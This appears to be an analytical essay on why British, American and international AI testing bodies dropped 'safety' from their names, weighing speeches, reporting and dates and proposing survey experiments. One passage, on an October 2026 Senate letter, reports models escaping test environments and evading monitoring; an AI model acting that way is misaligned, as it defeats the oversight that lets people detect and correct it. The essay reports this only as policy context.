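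Vance complained that governments were too afraid of AI's risks, regulated AI too much, and used regulation to censor. Three days later, Kyle renamed the UK institute in a speech that answered each complaint. His department published the speech as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

| Complaint | Vance in Paris, 11 February 2025 | Kyle in Munich, 14 February 2025 |
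| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimism | Conferences on new technology are often "too risk averse" | "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" |
| Regulation | Too much of it "could kill a transformative industry" | Testing is not "a barrier to market access" |
| Censorship | American AI will not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship" | The institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" |

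The match is close enough that Kyle probably had American objections in mind, but he may not have taken them from this speech, since Republicans had been making them for some time.

Vance's examples had little to do with testing frontier models. He complained about the European Union's online content law, the Digital Services Act, and its data protection law, the GDPR. He said he wanted the internet to be "a safe place", but distinguished between keeping a predator away from a child and keeping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also listed national security among the things AI would improve. A tester who checked models for help with nerve agents could have agreed with nearly all of this. But "safety" also referred to content moderation and European compliance paperwork, so people who disliked either could easily come to distrust weapons tests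 done under the name "AI safety".

Some of Vance's allies went further than he did. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, praised the speech for rejecting "risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Both organisations usually oppose regulation, so their reactions are better evidence of what the word "safety" meant to its opponents than of how it sounded to most people in Washington.

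The best evidence that the administration disliked the word itself is NIST's March 2025 agreement with its research partners, which Wired reported no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or fairness. The partners' group was still called the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Officials evidently associated "AI safety" with the language of diversity and fairness, which they were removing across the government.

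### Officials who went on using it

The word was not truly unusable, because Lutnick still talked about safe models shortly before the centre was renamed. On 27 May 2025, a week before he announced the new name, he told an awards ceremony that people needed somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?" Deadline reported the remark, and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes it. Lutnick added, "we're not going to regulate it." He was apparently happy to offer safety as a service to customers, as long as it wasn't mistaken for regulation.

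Two days later, Axios reported that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. The name fits the way Lutnick was talking that week, so the report and his remarks support each other. It is not known who changed the plan or why.

NIST's consortium also kept "Safety" in its name until 29 May 2026, almost a year after Lutnick dropped the word from the centre's name. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the consortium seems to have done little in that time and officials may have forgotten about it.

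The case that "safety" had become unusable is weaker still in Britain. Meyer interpreted the renaming as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump, and noted that Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. That is plausible, but the evidence is all circumstantial. Kyle gave another explanation in an ITN interview that week, which Brooksl posted online. He said he had watched the institute work on chemical, biological and radiological dangers for six or seven months, and wanted a name that described this work. He also said that the government was "making sure that AI is safe" and wanted to contribute to global safety. In Munich he warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", a warning Vance might well have dismissed.

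So Kyle kept using the word "safety" and kept the concern behind it, and changed only the institute's name. He may have wanted to remove a small irritant in relations with Washington, which would be sensible for a minister. But that would mean the word was inconvenient in Washington, even if no British politician or voter objected to it.

### Replacements other than "security"

Several bodies dropped "safety" without replacing it with "security". The clearest example is the international network of government testers, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group had become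 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

The British government attributed the name change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, and did not mention any American objection. The members had agreed to the change at a meeting in San Diego. They included the United States, whose own testing body had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. A neutral name would have made it easier for the Americans to stay, but "security", which Britain was already using, would have done so too, and the members chose "measurement" instead. National security is an awkward basis for a network that includes Japan, Kenya and the European Union, because members would hesitate to share the results that mattered most, whereas they could much more easily share a common method for measuring models.

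NIST made a similar choice in May 2026, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop traced the change to a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan and described it as part of "the trend away from safety".

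The task groups complicate that description. One of the six is working on a tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use with ARIA, NIST's programme for testing AI with ordinary users. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security. The oddest is the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, or BENGAL, which will look for ways to address misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, bad reasoning and attacks on models.

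Ten months after the Action Plan directed NIST to delete references to misinformation from its risk framework, NIST has put the word in the job description of BENGAL, a group with "bias" in its name. The difference is that BENGAL's work is for the intelligence agencies. It works with IARPA, which funds research for them, and aims to let analysts use language models with confidence. A false answer given to an analyst is a security problem, so NIST can study the error without appearing to police anyone's speech. But it will study the errors that matter to analysts, which are unlikely to include a model ranking job applicants by ethnicity.

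### What the public expected

In Munich, Kyle justified the British name by saying that the change brought the institute into line with "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". In his letter ten days later, he shortened this to "public expectations". He cited no survey on either occasion. In the ITN interview, he said he wanted "to be honest with the public" about the institute's work.

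These are different claims, because someone can expect an AI institute to study weapons and still prefer the word "safety". The appeal to honesty doesn't depend on what the public expects or prefers. It is also Kyle's best argument, because most of the institute's work already concerned catastrophic capabilities. But his own department muddled it. The UK government's press release said that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach "from today", which implies a change, although the institute had supposedly been doing this work all along.

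There seems to be no published experiment that compares the two names, although one would be easy to run. A polling company could describe the same institute to two random groups, call it the AI Safety Institute for one and the AI Security Institute for the other, and ask both groups two questions:

- Which of these subjects would you expect this institute to study: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, discrimination, false information, or AI that people cannot control?
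- Should the government spend more on it, less, or about the same?

The first question tests Kyle's claim about expectations and the second tests popularity. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that give some answer in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 people per group, and detecting one between 50% and 60% takes fewer than 400. The UK institute's persuasion experiments had more than 76,000 participants, so the government could have tested its claim about the public at very little cost.

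The only public vote on any of these names was a poor test of them. Before Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence", he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between that and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below half a percentage point, but Trump's followers are not a random sample of Americans. He also did not offer "artificial intelligence" as an option.

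News headlines provide a little indirect evidence that the public still understood the word "safety". In November 2026, 17 months after Lutnick's announcement, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) had the headline "Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House". ABC News ran the same story under almost the same headline. The centre's actual name would have confused most readers, and the editors evidently expected "AI safety" to tell them what it does. The headlines are hard to reconcile with the idea that the word had become unusable outside government, though they don't show that readers like it.

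### Whether the new name protected the testers

The survival argument is most plausible for the United States. In February 2025 NIST expected to lose many of its staff, and Axios (2025) reported on the threat under the headline "How AI safety is dying in government". A new name could have let Lutnick tell Trump that he had abolished Biden's institute while keeping the people who ran its tests. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, took roughly this view in the statement MacKenzie published, and attributed the centre's survival partly to cross-party support. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would keep evaluating the safety of AI systems.

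The dates weaken this argument. Axios reported on 29 May 2025 that the institute had already narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body. It was still called the AI Safety Institute when that happened, so the new name did not save it from the worst threat it had faced. Nor did the new name win over both parties, because according to the same report, Republicans and Democrats had both considered the institute important under Biden. Officials may have spared it because they were already planning to change it, but nobody has said so publicly.

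Security arguments may have helped even though the name didn't. When the institute faced cuts, its defenders talked about weapons and China. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the savings would be trivial but "the cost to our national security would be immense". He said the country would lose its means of spotting when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks. Carson argued that competition from China was a reason to give NIST more resources. Neither argument required a new name, which suggests that a tester can make a security argument without adopting a security identity.

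The best evidence that "safety" had become unusable comes from NIST's consortium, which kept the word in its name under Trump and whose work seems to have stalled. NIST wrote on its Q&A page that it expected the group's activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", after the renaming. The centre, which had changed its name in 2025, kept working throughout. The old label may have been a liability, but the consortium would have been easier to neglect than the centre under any name, because it depends on hundreds of outside organisations and on agreements that NIST was rewriting.

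Testing institutes in other countries have kept the word "safety" without obvious harm. Japan's AI Safety Institute still hosts the international network's original mission statement on its website, and Singapore's has kept the word while leading joint tests of fraud and data leaks. Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025, weeks before the network dropped the word. None of these institutes answers to Trump, so they are weak evidence of what was possible in Washington, but they are more relevant to Britain, which is also an American ally with its own government and voters.

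The new name gave the US centre little protection from later troubles. By November 2026 it had no permanent director, officials had stopped it from publishing standalone assessments of American models, and its staff were taking informal instructions from the White House. Carson had warned in June 2025 that lawmakers still needed to give the centre enough resources and authority, and they have not done so. A defender could fairly reply that the new name was only meant to prevent abolition. That is a much smaller benefit than a working, independent tester, and the centre's escape from DOGE's cuts suggests that it might have survived under the old name.

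### The word comes back

By May 2026, journalists were again describing American policy in terms of safety. An Axios headline was "U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety". Commerce had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been renegotiated and were still in force. Axios called this a sharp change from rapid innovation "without guardrails".

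Axios used the word "safety", but the officials it quoted talked about security and measurement. At the end of that month NIST removed "Safety" from its consortium's name, even though policy was moving towards testing. Trump titled his June order on early access to models "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". In it he boasted of slashing constraints on developers and of "accelerating responsible AI adoption". NIST had removed the phrase "responsible AI" from its partners' instructions 15 months earlier, so either the phrase had become acceptable again or officials had stopped checking for it.

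State legislators were more willing to use such words. California's governor vetoed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in 2024, then signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act a year later. The second law also demanded less of developers, so the word "safe" may not have been the handicap. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, whose title includes two of the suspect words, "responsible" and "safety".

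On 13 October 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* announced a letter from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. They wanted NIST and the US centre to speed up work on "AI safety and security" standards, and they wanted the administration to give the centre the money and expertise to keep up.

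This is good evidence that a Republican senator could put his name to a campaign for AI safety in 2026, but the announcement came from the committee's Democratic staff, who put "AI safety" in its headline. The letter's main request, as they quote it, is for a national response built on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI". The senators also asked for federal tests of "serious national security risks", so they used both vocabularies. They worried most about models getting out of human control, a risk Lutnick's remit does not mention, and they wrote about it to the Director of National Intelligence. By then at least some legislators saw loss of control as a security concern, and it no longer mattered much which word they used.

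Trump responded to public worry by changing a different word, replacing "artificial" with "super". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the September order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc adds that the chief executives or presidents of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the order's second page alongside Trump, and that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress.

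"Super intelligence" is an odd term to choose for reassurance. Researchers who fear that humans will lose control of AI have used "superintelligence" for decades to mean a system far more capable than any person. The administration had avoided "safety" partly because it sounded alarmist, yet it named its safety tester after the kind of system these researchers fear.

### Priorities or packaging

Paulo Carvao, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the American renaming of 2025 was important. That July, Carvao (2025) wrote that "language is never neutral" and that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. The opposing view is that a new name changes little of substance. The centre's third name is the best example, because NIST changed "AI" to "SI" on the centre's page and left its tasks almost unchanged.

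Carvao wrote that the name was a "mark" of new priorities, which could be true even if the name had no effect on anything. A stronger claim would be that a new name causes new priorities, in which case we would expect the name to change before the priorities do.

| Body | Work or instructions changed | Name changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute | Early 2024, when it turned away from bias | February 2025 |
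| NIST consortium | March 2025, in the new partner agreement | May 2026 |
| US centre, second name | June 2025 | June 2025 |
| International network | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| US centre, third name | Almost no change so far | September or October 2026 |

The name did not clearly change before the priorities in any of these cases. The consortium is the clearest example. Its members worked for 14 months under instructions that omitted AI safety while "Safety" was still in its name, so the name was a poor guide to NIST's priorities. This supports Carvao's modest claim about the centre's second name, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced along with new duties. It counts against the stronger claim that changing the names changed the priorities.

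Names could still have slower effects that a list of dates would not show. A researcher who cares about discrimination may not apply for a job at a security institute, and one who works there may not propose a study that sounds out of place. The research could narrow in this way without a minister forbidding anything. Job applications, rejected proposals and records of how staff spend their time would show whether this is happening, but neither tester publishes them. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI would also help, since Commerce renegotiated them to reflect the centre's new directives. If the 2024 and 2026 texts list the same kinds of test, that would considerably strengthen the packaging view.

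An experiment could separate the effect of the name from the effect of the instructions that usually come with it. Researchers could give a few hundred science managers the same list of 20 possible AI tests and the same imaginary budget to divide among them. They would tell half the managers that they work for an AI Safety Institute and the other half that they work for an AI Security Institute. If the second group gave noticeably less to tests for discrimination or emotional dependence, the name alone would be narrowing the testing.
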